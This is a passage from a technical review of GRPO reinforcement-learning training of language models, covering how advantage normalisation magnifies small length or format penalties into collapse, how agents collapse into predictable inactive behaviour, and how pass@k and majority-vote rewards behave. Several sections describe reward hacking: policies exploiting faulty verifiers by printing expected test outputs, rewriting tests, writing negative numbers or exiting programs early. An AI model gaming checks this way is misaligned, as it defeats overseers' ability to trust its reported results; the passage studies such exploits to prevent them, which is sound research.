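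The runs without division are the best evidence that magnification causes the collapse. Without it, the five wrong answers in the example would have advantages between +0.13 and −0.12, while the right answer in the mixed group would have +0.68. Phantom advantages would still push towards short answers, but much more weakly than real ones push towards correct answers. Replacing GRPO with GSPO, which keeps the division, did not prevent the collapse.

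The same mistake is easy to make in ordinary training software. The DAPO trainer in verl has a setting that makes its filter use the total score instead of correctness. Yu changed only this setting and got these results from one run of each version:

| Filter uses | Accuracy before and after | Average length before and after | Steps that needed more sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 71.6% → 16.0% | 266 → 14 tokens | 0 of 40 |
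| Correctness | 71.4% → 76.3% | 271 → 310 tokens | 29 of 40 |

When the filter used the total score, nearly every group counted as informative, so the trainer never needed to sample replacements, and it gave no error or warning. DAPO's length penalty applies to wrong answers as well as right ones, so total scores can differ even in a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. Its correctness filter therefore removes groups whose scores differ only because of length, as well as groups that provide no training signal.

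Some shaping terms did not cause a collapse. When Yu reversed the penalty so that the longest wrong answer scored best, all three versions finished between 73.6% and 75.4%. When wrong answers lost reward only for omitting the marker that introduces the final result, they finished between 73.6% and 76.9%. A policy can write more text or add a marker and still solve the problem, but a one-token answer leaves no room for reasoning. These were single runs of 40 steps, so they do not show that such terms are safe in longer training.

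A format penalty can also make a collapse permanent. *CIGPO* (2026) describes a GRPO run that trained a document-reading agent. At step 200, every attempt received the lowest possible format score and all the advantages were zero, so training could no longer correct the format. The log does not show that the format penalty started the collapse.

The risk that length and format terms take over training depends on how often the policy fails. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 91.3% of GSM8K problems before training, and at most one group in 32 contained only wrong answers. But developers often add shaping terms because a task is too hard for the model, and all-wrong groups are most common on such tasks.

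### Agents that learned to be predictable

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a similar collapse in agents that take many actions. The main test was ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. An agent has up to 50 actions and gets a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. To provide feedback during the attempt, Wang also rewarded the agent for predicting what it would observe next, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A program checked each prediction and gave the reward

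λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

where Φₜ is the accuracy of the prediction at step t, from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.1.

This term is also small over a whole attempt. The differences add up to λ times the change in accuracy from first to last, which is at most 0.1, compared with 10 for success. But the software normalised the rewards of individual steps, pooling up to 200 of them from four attempts, and these rewards can vary a lot from step to step even when they cancel over an attempt.

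Wang proves that the coefficient cancels when all attempts in a group fail. The reward is then

Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ − pᵢ

where C is the task reward that all attempts share, sᵢ is the prediction score and pᵢ is a small penalty for invalid actions. Subtracting the mean removes C. If λs varies much more than p, the advantage approaches (sᵢ − s̄)/σₛ, which does not contain λ. If the penalties vary much more, the advantage depends only on them, and λ drops out again. The coefficient matters only when the two vary by similar amounts.

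Three runs with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 matched this expectation. The largest advantages in failed groups were about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, and each policy's success rate ended at 1% or less. This test alone cannot show whether the predictions or the invalid-action penalties caused the collapse, since λ cancels either way, but the runs with only the penalty never collapsed.

Training collapsed in eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the division, across models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In replays of the smallest model, the collapsed policy visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. Its predictions were perfect because almost nothing changed, and it completed no tasks. The paper's title refers to a philosophical puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprises would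 not stay in a dark room.

The table shows success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the last six tests of each run:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with it | 1.0% |
| The same, reducing λ to zero slowly | 0.0% |
| The same, reducing λ to zero early | 40.1% |
| The same, excluding groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
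| No division by the standard deviation, with the prediction reward | 51.6% |
| No division, without the prediction reward | 52.6% |

The schedule that avoided collapse removed the prediction reward early in training, while the agent was still getting better at its tasks. With the slower schedule, the policy began to collapse when λ was about 0.068, and it did not recover during about 30 more steps with λ close to zero. Wang also took a collapsed run, switched off the division and trained for 50 more steps, but the policy had no successes in any of the 11 tests. Every attempt was failing by then, so the task reward gave the policy nothing to learn from. An early schedule therefore works only if developers know in advance when the collapse will start. Larger models did not consistently collapse earlier or later. Success first reached zero at step 30 for the smallest model, 85 for the middle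 one and 65 for the largest.

Magnified noise is also harmful, but it did not cause the same collapse. When random numbers with the same variance replaced the prediction reward, success fell to 23.4% rather than zero. A policy can't learn to raise a random reward, so a complete collapse seems to require a reward term that the policy can control.

Training with the same prediction reward did not collapse under other ways of computing advantages. RLOO, which does not divide by the group's spread, reached 40.6%, compared with 44.8% without the prediction reward. A method that divides by the spread of the whole batch reached 48.4%, compared with 55.2% without it. PPO reached 37.5% with the prediction reward. The collapse occurred only when training divided by the group's own spread, so the group average did not cause it.

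Most of these results come from single runs with one family of models and a quarter of the usual training budget. The repeated collapses are more reliable than the exact differences between the methods that didn't collapse. In a second environment, a simulated online shop, the prediction reward cut the success rate from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division restored it to 59.4%.

### Several goals and learned rewards

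When training adds several rewards together, the one that varies most can dominate even in mixed groups. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between each reward and GRPO's advantage is

σₖ / σ

where σₖ is the standard deviation of reward k and σ that of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy learns almost entirely from the second, whichever matters more to the developers.

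They trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. In the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred each version's translations to those of the untrained model:

| Method | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
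| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Under GRPO, the model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. The judge rated the other two models higher after GRPO training than before, but all three improved more with MO-GRPO.

MO-GRPO subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together. Dr. GRPO removes the division altogether, which doesn't stop the reward with the larger spread from dominating the sum. On English-to-Chinese translation with the same Llama model, Dr. GRPO's translations won 28.3% of comparisons, compared with 33.2% for GRPO's.

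Separate normalisation suits goals that deserve equal weight, but it is risky for a minor length penalty. The penalty would count as much as correctness in groups with both right and wrong answers, and would still get full-size advantages in groups where every answer is wrong. *GDPO* (2026) also normalises each reward separately, then rescales the combined advantages across the batch. Wang tested a similar method that capped the prediction reward's contribution. It avoided the collapse, but two runs completed 27.9% and 32.1% of 140 test games, while plain GRPO without the prediction reward completed 42.9% and 40.7%.

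Learned reward models can produce tiny score differences without any shaping term. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Pref-GRPO* when training FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator. Similar images got almost identical scores, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnified the gaps. Training on one reward model produced oversaturated images, and training on another produced unnaturally dark ones, even as scores rose.

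One remedy uses a model that compares images in pairs and rewards each image by the share of comparisons it wins. A generator trained this way scored 69.5% on a test of how well images match their prompts, compared with 63.6% for the best generator trained on individual scores and 61.3% for the untrained one. Three measures of image quality not used in training also improved.

But pairwise comparison does not remove the magnification. If a comparison model ranks eight images consistently, their win rates always run from 0 to 1 and their advantages from −1.53 to +1.53, no matter how similar the images are. The gain more likely comes from better judgements about which image is best. Some of it may also come from using a different model for comparisons than the ones used for individual scores. A group of eight images needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores.

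### What the remedies cost

Filtering by correctness works well if the task has a clear right or wrong result. It does not work in the simulated shop, where partial credit gives different scores to imperfect attempts. It also uses up samples. The DAPO trainer needed 69 rounds of sampling when filtering by correctness, compared with 40 when filtering by total score. On ALFWorld, excluding failed groups removed 23–77% of samples at each step, which may explain why success remained about 10 points below plain GRPO without the prediction reward. Occasional random errors by the verifier seem less of a problem. When Yu reversed 5% of its verdicts in one run and 15% in another, estimated accuracy stayed near 75%.

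Removing the division needs no extra samples and ensures that a smaller penalty coefficient has a smaller effect. It was also the most successful remedy in Wang's experiments. However, it gives less weight to very easy and very hard problems, which slowed learning on the hardest ones in Bay and Yearick's simulation.

Developers can also apply length terms only to right answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 1,200 steps with different reward designs. All eight designs that applied a continuously varying length term to wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the other six. That design rewarded only short right answers. One run of it kept 84.4% accuracy on MATH problems, while another fell to 59.6%.

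Lee and colleagues conclude that a length term on wrong answers triggers collapse even with a coefficient as small as 0.01. The evidence is thin, because they ran each coefficient above zero only once and the failed run without the term declined in almost the same way. The formula printed for these runs also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, the opposite of what they assume in their explanation.

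Limiting length terms to right answers leaves two problems. In a group where every answer is right, the rewards differ only by length, so the length coefficient cancels as before. In a mixed group, a long right answer can receive a reward below the group's average. *DRPO* (2025) gives the example of three right answers with rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 after a length penalty, and three wrong ones with 0. The mean is 0.255, so training makes the third right answer less likely. *SmartThinker* (2026) warns that this can discourage the longer reasoning that hard problems need.

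Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, adjusts the bonus for short right answers as training proceeds. It measures length against a moving average and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. Their model's answers to MATH problems shrank from an average of 5,553 tokens to 2,134, while accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.4%. On the hardest fifth of difficulty levels, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The method also adds several settings that developers may need to tune.

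Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a length factor instead of adding a penalty:

r = R / (1 + αℓ/ℓ̄)

R is the original reward, ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ̄ is the group's average length, and α sets how strongly length affects the reward. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 still gets 0 at any length. The method, GR³, also works with graded rewards, unlike a rule that applies only to fully correct answers. After 800 steps, the model trained with GR³ scored 44.0% on AIME 2024 using about 8,800 tokens per answer, while the one trained with plain GRPO scored 41.0% using about 12,900.

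GR³ assumes that rewards are never negative. If wrong answers scored −1, as in DAPO, dividing by a number that grows with length would make long wrong answers score higher than short ones. In a group where every answer is right, the longest still get negative advantages, so Li and colleagues choose α to protect typical good answers in mixed groups.

Length terms can't always be left out. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers grew out of control when the developers removed the length penalty from a reward with several parts. When training needs a length term, Yu recommends measuring the share of groups in which every answer fails before adding the term, then tracking that share and the average answer length. In the runs that collapsed, length fell before accuracy did.

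## What happens when the verifier can be fooled

A policy can exploit a scoring program just as it can exploit a learned reward model. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on yes-or-no legal questions, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward was a weighted sum of the numbers of case citations, legal jargon terms and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

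During training, the measured reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. On 320 new questions, the model almost stopped giving answers:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
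| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention, but the model may have run out of tokens. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, while the reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, which would not fit. In the second half of training, responses averaged about 250 tokens, so the limit probably cut off many before the final line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the two explanations without testing the model at a higher limit. The higher accuracy when the model did answer is based on only about 35 responses, too few to show that its legal reasoning was intact.

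They also tracked a score that gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Its average fell only from +0.10 before training to +0.03 afterwards, because right answers fell from 50% to 7.2% while wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 3.7%. A count of missing answers would have revealed the collapse much sooner. On a smaller test set, accuracy had already dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, despite a KL penalty.

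Sahoo and Shenk propose several remedies but did not test them. One is to add a reward for correctness. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 under the original reward, while the average response late in training scored about 1.0, so the bonus would have to exceed roughly 2 for a short correct answer to score as well as a long response that gives no verdict. They also suggest penalising missing answers, asking for the answer first, and rewarding only citations that appear in a case database. Checking a citation's form does not establish that the case exists. Their program accepted all 12 case names it found in one set of responses, but it required only that each party's name have at least three letters.

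### The arithmetic of a rare exploit

This reward never measured correctness, so the drop in accuracy is not surprising. Verifiers that do check results can also have loopholes. Wang and colleagues list agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their code.

Suppose a programming problem is too hard for the policy, and one answer in a group of eight passes by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. The other seven are honest attempts that fail. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the exploit gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38. A correct solution among seven failures would get the same +2.65, because GRPO computes advantages only from the rewards.

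The advantages change as the exploit spreads:

| Exploits in a group of 8 | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none left |

Once all eight answers use the exploit, they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. The reward no longer strengthens the exploit on that problem, but it doesn't weaken it either. If an honest attempt reappears and fails, its advantage of −2.65 pushes the policy back towards the exploit. If the honest attempt succeeds, it earns the same reward as the seven exploits, and every advantage is zero again.

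The exploit can also displace a method that often works. If honest attempts pass half the time and the exploit is still rare, the exploit's advantage is about +1 in a large group, while honest attempts average about zero. The exploit has no advantage only when honest attempts always pass. Exploits are therefore reinforced most strongly on problems that the policy cannot otherwise solve.

Larger groups are more likely to include rare exploits, just as they are more likely to include rare correct answers. If the policy exploits the verifier in 1% of its responses, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one such response, compared with 47% of groups of 64. A single exploit among 63 failures gets an advantage of +7.94.

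A value model would not solve this problem, because it learns to predict the verifier's rewards. If one answer in eight passes, an accurate value model predicts 0.125 before the answer begins. If that prediction is used only as a baseline, the first token of the exploit gets an advantage of +0.875 and the first token of an honest failure gets −0.125. GRPO gives the same advantages when it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. As the exploit spreads, the prediction rises towards 1 and the exploit's advantage shrinks towards zero.

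In long tasks, a value model might even help the policy learn an exploit faster. Suppose the value model's prediction jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 when a coding agent opens the test file for editing. With heavy bootstrapping, that step gets an advantage of about +0.8, so training strongly reinforces it. GRPO gives every step of the attempt the same advantage, whether or not the step helped. This difference follows from the formulas, but it would take an experiment to show how much it matters in practice.

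### How rewarded traits spread

In the simplest models of training, a trait becomes more common if answers that have it receive higher rewards than other answers to the same prompt. GRPO bases its updates on this comparison. Training is more complicated in real networks, where answers share parameters and changing one trait can change others.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested this with answer length. In some settings, GRPO made answers longer even though longer answers tended to receive lower rewards than shorter ones to the same prompt. In all three settings, a calculation from the model before training correctly predicted whether length would rise or fall early in training. The calculation accounted for how easily changes to the model's parameters could alter different behaviours. An undesirable trait may therefore become more common even if the reward slightly disfavours it.

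Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to identify which pressures favour misaligned traits, those that conflict with what developers intend, so that developers can address the cause.

### How one false reward affects the other answers

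In the group of eight, the exploit also lowers the advantages of the seven honest attempts, which would otherwise all be zero. *STAR-GRPO* points out that reducing the exploit's advantage afterwards does not undo this, because the exploit's reward has already changed the group's mean and standard deviation.

Suppose that a second check casts doubt on the exploit, so the algorithm gives it a weight of 0.1 and every honest answer a weight of 1. The result depends on where the algorithm applies the weight:

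| Treatment of the exploit | Exploit's advantage | Each honest answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Weight applied after normalisation | +0.26 | −0.38 |
| Weight also applied to the mean and standard deviation | +0.84 | −0.12 |
| Method proposed in *STAR-GRPO* | at most 0.10 in size | at most 0.014 in size |

Applying the weight to the mean and standard deviation protects the honest answers better, but it leaves the exploit with a larger advantage. This is because giving the exploit less weight also shrinks the standard deviation, and dividing by it magnifies the exploit's advantage again. To avoid this, the proposed method estimates one spread for the whole batch and limits the influence of extreme rewards. It also shrinks all the advantages in a group when most of the group's rewards look doubtful.

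The method scores every answer twice and gives an answer less weight if its training score is much higher than its second score. The two experiments applied this to learned scorers, but the arithmetic is the same for a verifier.

In the first experiment, the reward model scored the wrong text. Language models represent tokens as numbers, which differ between models. The researchers passed the numbers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy to a Qwen-based reward model without converting them, so the reward model decoded them as different text. Plain GRPO raised the resulting score from −1.9 to 9.6, above the 8.9 of a reference answer, and the policy's answers soon reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. With the new method, the score for correctly converted text rose from 3.1 to 4.9.

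We can learn little about the weights from that comparison, because the new method also trained on the correctly converted score. The average weight never fell below 0.98, so most answers counted almost fully. Much of the improvement may have come from fixing the conversion.

The second experiment, the rubric comparison described earlier, is a fairer test because both versions trained on the same score for medical answers. The new method finished with a lower training score than plain GRPO (0.549 against 0.564) but a higher score from the independent judge. The gap between the training score and the judge's score was 0.23 with the new method and 0.29 with plain GRPO, so the weights reduced the over-optimisation, but most of the gap remained.

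A second check helps only if its result differs from the first. The paper proves that comparing the two scores can't reveal an exploit that raises both by the same amount. Two language models used as judges may well both overrate confident or well-formatted answers.

### When an easy reward displaces a hard one

Sometimes only one part of the reward has a loophole. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems with two rewards. One gave a point for the correct answer. The other imitated a faulty grader and gave a point for any negative number, although only about 5% of the problems had negative answers.

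The table shows pass@4 (at least one of four answers correct) and the share of answers that were negative:

| Training | 1.7B, pass@4 | 1.7B, negative | 4B, pass@4 | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 48.1% | 3.6% | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| GRPO, equal weights | 2.6% | 99.9% | 4.1% | 100% |
| Dr. GRPO, equal weights | 3.6% | 100% | 3.9% | 100% |
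| GRPO, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 4.0% | 99.9% | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| GRPO, second reward only for correct answers | 49.4% | 3.3% | 63.2% | 4.1% |

With equal weights, a wrong negative number gets the same reward as a correct positive one. The policy can always write a minus sign but cannot always solve the problem, so writing the minus sign brings more reward on average. Dr. GRPO therefore fails too, even though it does not divide by the standard deviation. MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately, also ended with 100% or nearly 100% negative answers.

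Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 should favour solving the problem whenever the policy succeeds more than about one time in nine. But if a group contains no correct answer, its rewards are only 0 and 0.1, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the effect of the small weight, as it does with small length penalties. A single negative number among seven other wrong answers again gets an advantage of +2.65. The smaller model probably produced more such groups, which would explain why these weights protected only the larger one. Removing the division might have made the small weight safer, but the Dr. GRPO runs used equal weights, so they do not test this.

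The exploit can become common even after early progress. In a simplified simulation, the policy started with a 45% chance of trying to solve the problem and a 5% chance of using the exploit. At first, both strategies became more common as they displaced answers that earned nothing. The exploit then took over because it succeeded every time, while attempts to solve the problem sometimes failed.

The remedy in the table's last row makes the second reward conditional on the first:

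r = c(1 + a) / 2

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a is the second reward. A correct answer earns 0.5, or 1 if it also satisfies the second goal, and a wrong answer always earns 0. Li and colleagues also tested this rule with a reward for answers under 200 tokens. Adding that reward to correctness with equal weights shrank the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to an average of 9 tokens and cut its pass@4 to 22.0%. With the conditional rule, answers averaged 175 tokens and pass@4 was 58.1%, about 5 points below the score from training on correctness alone.

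A similar exploit appeared on programming problems. When the second reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, 98% of the smaller model's programs exited almost immediately and none of its sampled answers was correct. The conditional reward brought pass@4 back to 33.5%, close to the 32.5% from training on correctness alone.

The conditional reward works only if the first check is reliable. Li and colleagues suggest choosing this check by training briefly on each reward separately and keeping the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. This method picked correctness in all their tests. On the mathematics problems, training on the second reward alone moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as training on correctness alone. But a small change does not prove that a reward is sound, and the method assumes that at least one reward has no easy loophole.

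### Random and systematic errors

A verifier that makes random mistakes is much less dangerous than one with a loophole. If it reverses a fraction e of its verdicts at random, a right answer earns 1 − e on average and a wrong one earns e. The difference is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

With 15% of verdicts reversed, right answers still receive 0.7 more reward than wrong ones on average. As more verdicts are reversed, the average update on each problem becomes weaker and noisier, but it keeps its direction until half of them are reversed.

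This fits Yu's short runs with length penalties, in which reversing up to 15% of the verdicts did little harm. But the model could already solve most of those problems, and random errors should matter more on hard ones. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time and the verifier reverses 5% of its verdicts, about five wrong answers pass for every right one. A right answer is still more likely to pass than a wrong one, but it takes many more samples to detect the difference.

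Random errors can also break up silent groups. If all eight answers are wrong and 5% of wrong answers pass by mistake, about a third of such groups will contain at least one false success. A lone false success gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone exploit would. But random errors may favor a different kind of wrong answer next time, so their effects tend to cancel out, while those of an exploit add up because it succeeds every time.

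The verifier's error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm its errors will do. In Li and colleagues' experiment, only 0.7% of the smaller model's answers were negative numbers before training, so a check of those answers would have found very few false rewards. Training raised the share of negative answers to almost 100%. Yu's verifier made errors on up to 15% of answers, but the policy could not learn to trigger them.

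### Rewards from a majority vote

Some methods use no verifier and instead reward answers that agree with the rest of the group. *Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) samples several answers to a problem, finds the most common final result, and gives a reward of 1 to answers with that result and 0 to the rest. It needs no known solutions, so a model can train on the same problems it has to solve.

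Suppose the verifier rewards whichever answer is most common in a group of eight, and four answers are 12, three are 15 and one is 9. The four answers of 12 get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. If 15 is correct, training makes the correct answer less likely. Once all eight answers are 12, every advantage is zero, and the mistake is permanent unless something outside the vote corrects it.

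Average accuracy can still rise when the policy learns no new mathematics and only gives its most common answer to each problem more consistently. Suppose it solves one problem 50% of the time and another 20% of the time, for an average of 35%, and its most common answer is right for the first problem and wrong for the second. If it then gives only its most common answers, it gets the first problem right every time and the second wrong every time, which raises the average to 50%.

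Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, found a similar pattern when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 128 MATH problems. They chose the problems so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Training raised accuracy from 35.4% to 48.1%, close to the 50% that the model would reach by always giving its initial majority answer. After 200 steps, 66–79% of the problems measured had at least 95% of their sampled answers in agreement. This measurement excluded problems where the model's answers already agreed at the start. TTRL would look better on a more typical set of problems, where the majority is right more often.

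A bonus for rare answers can prevent this collapse. An answer whose result appears N times in a group of G gets an extra reward of −c log(N/G), where c sets the size of the bonus. Near collapse, seven answers in a group of eight agree and one differs. The odd one loses the majority reward of 1, but its bonus is larger by

c log 8 − c log(8/7) = c log 7

It therefore gets a positive advantage only if c is greater than 1/log 7, or 0.51.

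The bonus must be added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Near collapse, the division enlarges the gap between majority and minority rewards from 1 to about 3, so a bonus added afterwards must be about three times as large to reverse the drift. With c at 0.6, the share of collapsed problems stayed below 2% in all six runs that added the bonus before the division, but was 62–77% in the five runs that added it afterwards.

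However, the bonus favours rare answers whether they are right or wrong, so it cannot correct a wrong majority. Compared with TTRL alone, it raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was correct from 56.1% to 71.0%, but cut ordinary accuracy from 48.1% to 36.5%. Hwang and Hwang then had a separate model choose the best of 32 answers to each problem. Its choices were correct 60.3% of the time with the untrained policy, 56.9% after TTRL with the bonus and 52.6% after TTRL alone.

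## Whether training finds new solutions or repeats old ones

DeepSeekMath's GRPO run made right answers more common but did not help the model solve more problems when it had many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a stronger version of this pattern in many models. The trained models beat their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model produce its existing solutions more reliably but does not teach it new ones.

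### The pass@k experiments

Most of the comparisons used publicly released models that other teams had trained with GRPO. The mathematics models started from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, and the tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. Yue and colleagues also tested models on programming and on problems that include images.

Drawing just k answers and checking whether any is right gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Yue and colleagues drew a larger number n, up to 1,024, counted the c right answers and calculated

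pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 128 answers are right, pass@64 is 1 − (64 × 63)/(128 × 127), or about 75%.

On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points when each had 128 attempts per question (k = 128). On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more.

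Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
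| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on test problems came in the first 150 steps, before most of the loss in pass@256. Five other algorithms, including PPO with its value model, ended with a pass@256 of 67.0% to 69.7% on the test problems. None clearly improved on the base model, so the group average does not explain why pass@256 failed to rise.

Low entropy explains only part of the loss in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling random enough to match the base model's entropy, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

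### How accuracy can rise while pass@k falls

Average accuracy and pass@k depend on different problems. Suppose that training raises the success rate on one problem from 50% to 95% and lowers it on another from 5% to 0.1%:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 98.1% |
| After training | 95% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 53.1% |

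The trained policy does better than the untrained one with one or two attempts, but worse with three or more. Training helps little on problem 1 when many attempts are allowed, because the untrained policy already solved it almost every time in 64 attempts.

GRPO can reinforce only the answers it samples. Once the success rate on problem 2 has fallen to 0.1%, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight answers contain a correct one, so training can hardly raise the success rate again.

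Training on problem 2's own groups would on average raise its success rate, so the fall must have another cause. One possible cause is interference from problem 1, which supplies far more right answers to reinforce. If the model's usual method for problem 1 gives a wrong answer on problem 2, reinforcing that method on problem 1 can make the model use it more often on problem 2.

Common correct methods can also displace rare ones within a single problem, as in the earlier example of entropy collapse. This doesn't lower pass@k on that problem, but it can remove a method needed for another problem.

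### Rewarding rare proofs

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) looked for this neglect of rare solutions in theorem proving. Their policy wrote proofs in Lean, where a program checks every step, so a lucky guess cannot pass. They started from a DeepSeek prover and sampled 32 proofs for each theorem. On 200 held-out theorems, the GRPO-trained model did better than the starting model when given up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse when given several hundred.

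Making rare proofs more likely helps most when the policy gets many attempts at each theorem. Suppose training makes every correct proof 20% more likely, and the policy gets 512 attempts. A theorem with a success rate of 1 in 2 per attempt gains almost nothing, because the policy was already almost certain to prove it. For a theorem with a success rate of 1 in 512, the chance of finding at least one proof rises from 63% to 70%.

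He and colleagues ranked the proofs in each group by their probability under the starting model. Training often raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs but almost never raised that of the least likely ones. GRPO's formula gives all correct proofs in a group the same advantage, so He and colleagues suspect the optimiser causes this *rank bias*.

Their remedy reduces the reward for likely proofs:

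r = R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G)

R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, and rank runs from 1 for the most likely proof in the group to G for the least likely. Suppose only the most likely and least likely proofs in a group of eight are correct. Under GRPO, both get an advantage of +1.73. With the new reward, the most likely gets +1.43 and the least likely gets +2.00.

Taking more update steps on each batch also helps. The first steps push the likely proofs to the clipping limit, so the later steps act on the rare ones. The next table shows how many training theorems each version proved within 32 attempts. Training covered each theorem only once, so the policy had not been trained on a theorem before attempting it.

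| Training | Theorems proved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes over each batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO, three passes | 8,006 |
| Lower reward for likely proofs, one pass | 8,023 |
| Lower reward for likely proofs, two passes | 8,065 |

All the modified versions also used a KL penalty five times as strong as plain GRPO's. He et al. report that the stronger penalty helped keep pass@k from falling but was not enough to raise it much. By contrast, Yue et al. had found that a much weaker penalty lowered pass@128 and left accuracy about the same.

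In a larger run, the version with both changes proved 88.8% of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the starting model. DeepSeek's GRPO-trained version of the same prover reached 87.5%, so ordinary GRPO does not always reduce pass@128. These proofs had at most 512 tokens, and the rank bias may differ in models that reason at length.

### Four kinds of error

In *Beyond Sharpening*, Fan (2026) blames the training objective. Fan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for 150 steps and divided the model's errors on 500 MATH problems into four layers. The first layer contains errors that disappear when the model samples at a lower *temperature*, which makes likely tokens even more likely.

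| Layer of error | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Removed by lowering the temperature | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| 2. Removed by a majority vote of 16 answers | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| 3. Right result among the 16, but not the most common | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| 4. No right result among the 16 | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Total error with one answer | 61.2% | 48.6% |

All of the improvement is in the first two layers, which a user could remove without knowing the right answer. Fan calls this *sharpening* because the policy gives its most common answers more consistently. The third layer increased by only six problems, which could be due to chance. On harder competition problems, pass@16 fell from 56.7% to 53.7%.

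Fan's argument treats the policy's answers as a forecast. Let q(a) be the share of its answers that give the result a, and a* the right result. The Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecast is, equals 2q(a*) − Σ q(a)². Since pass@1 is simply q(a*), rearranging gives

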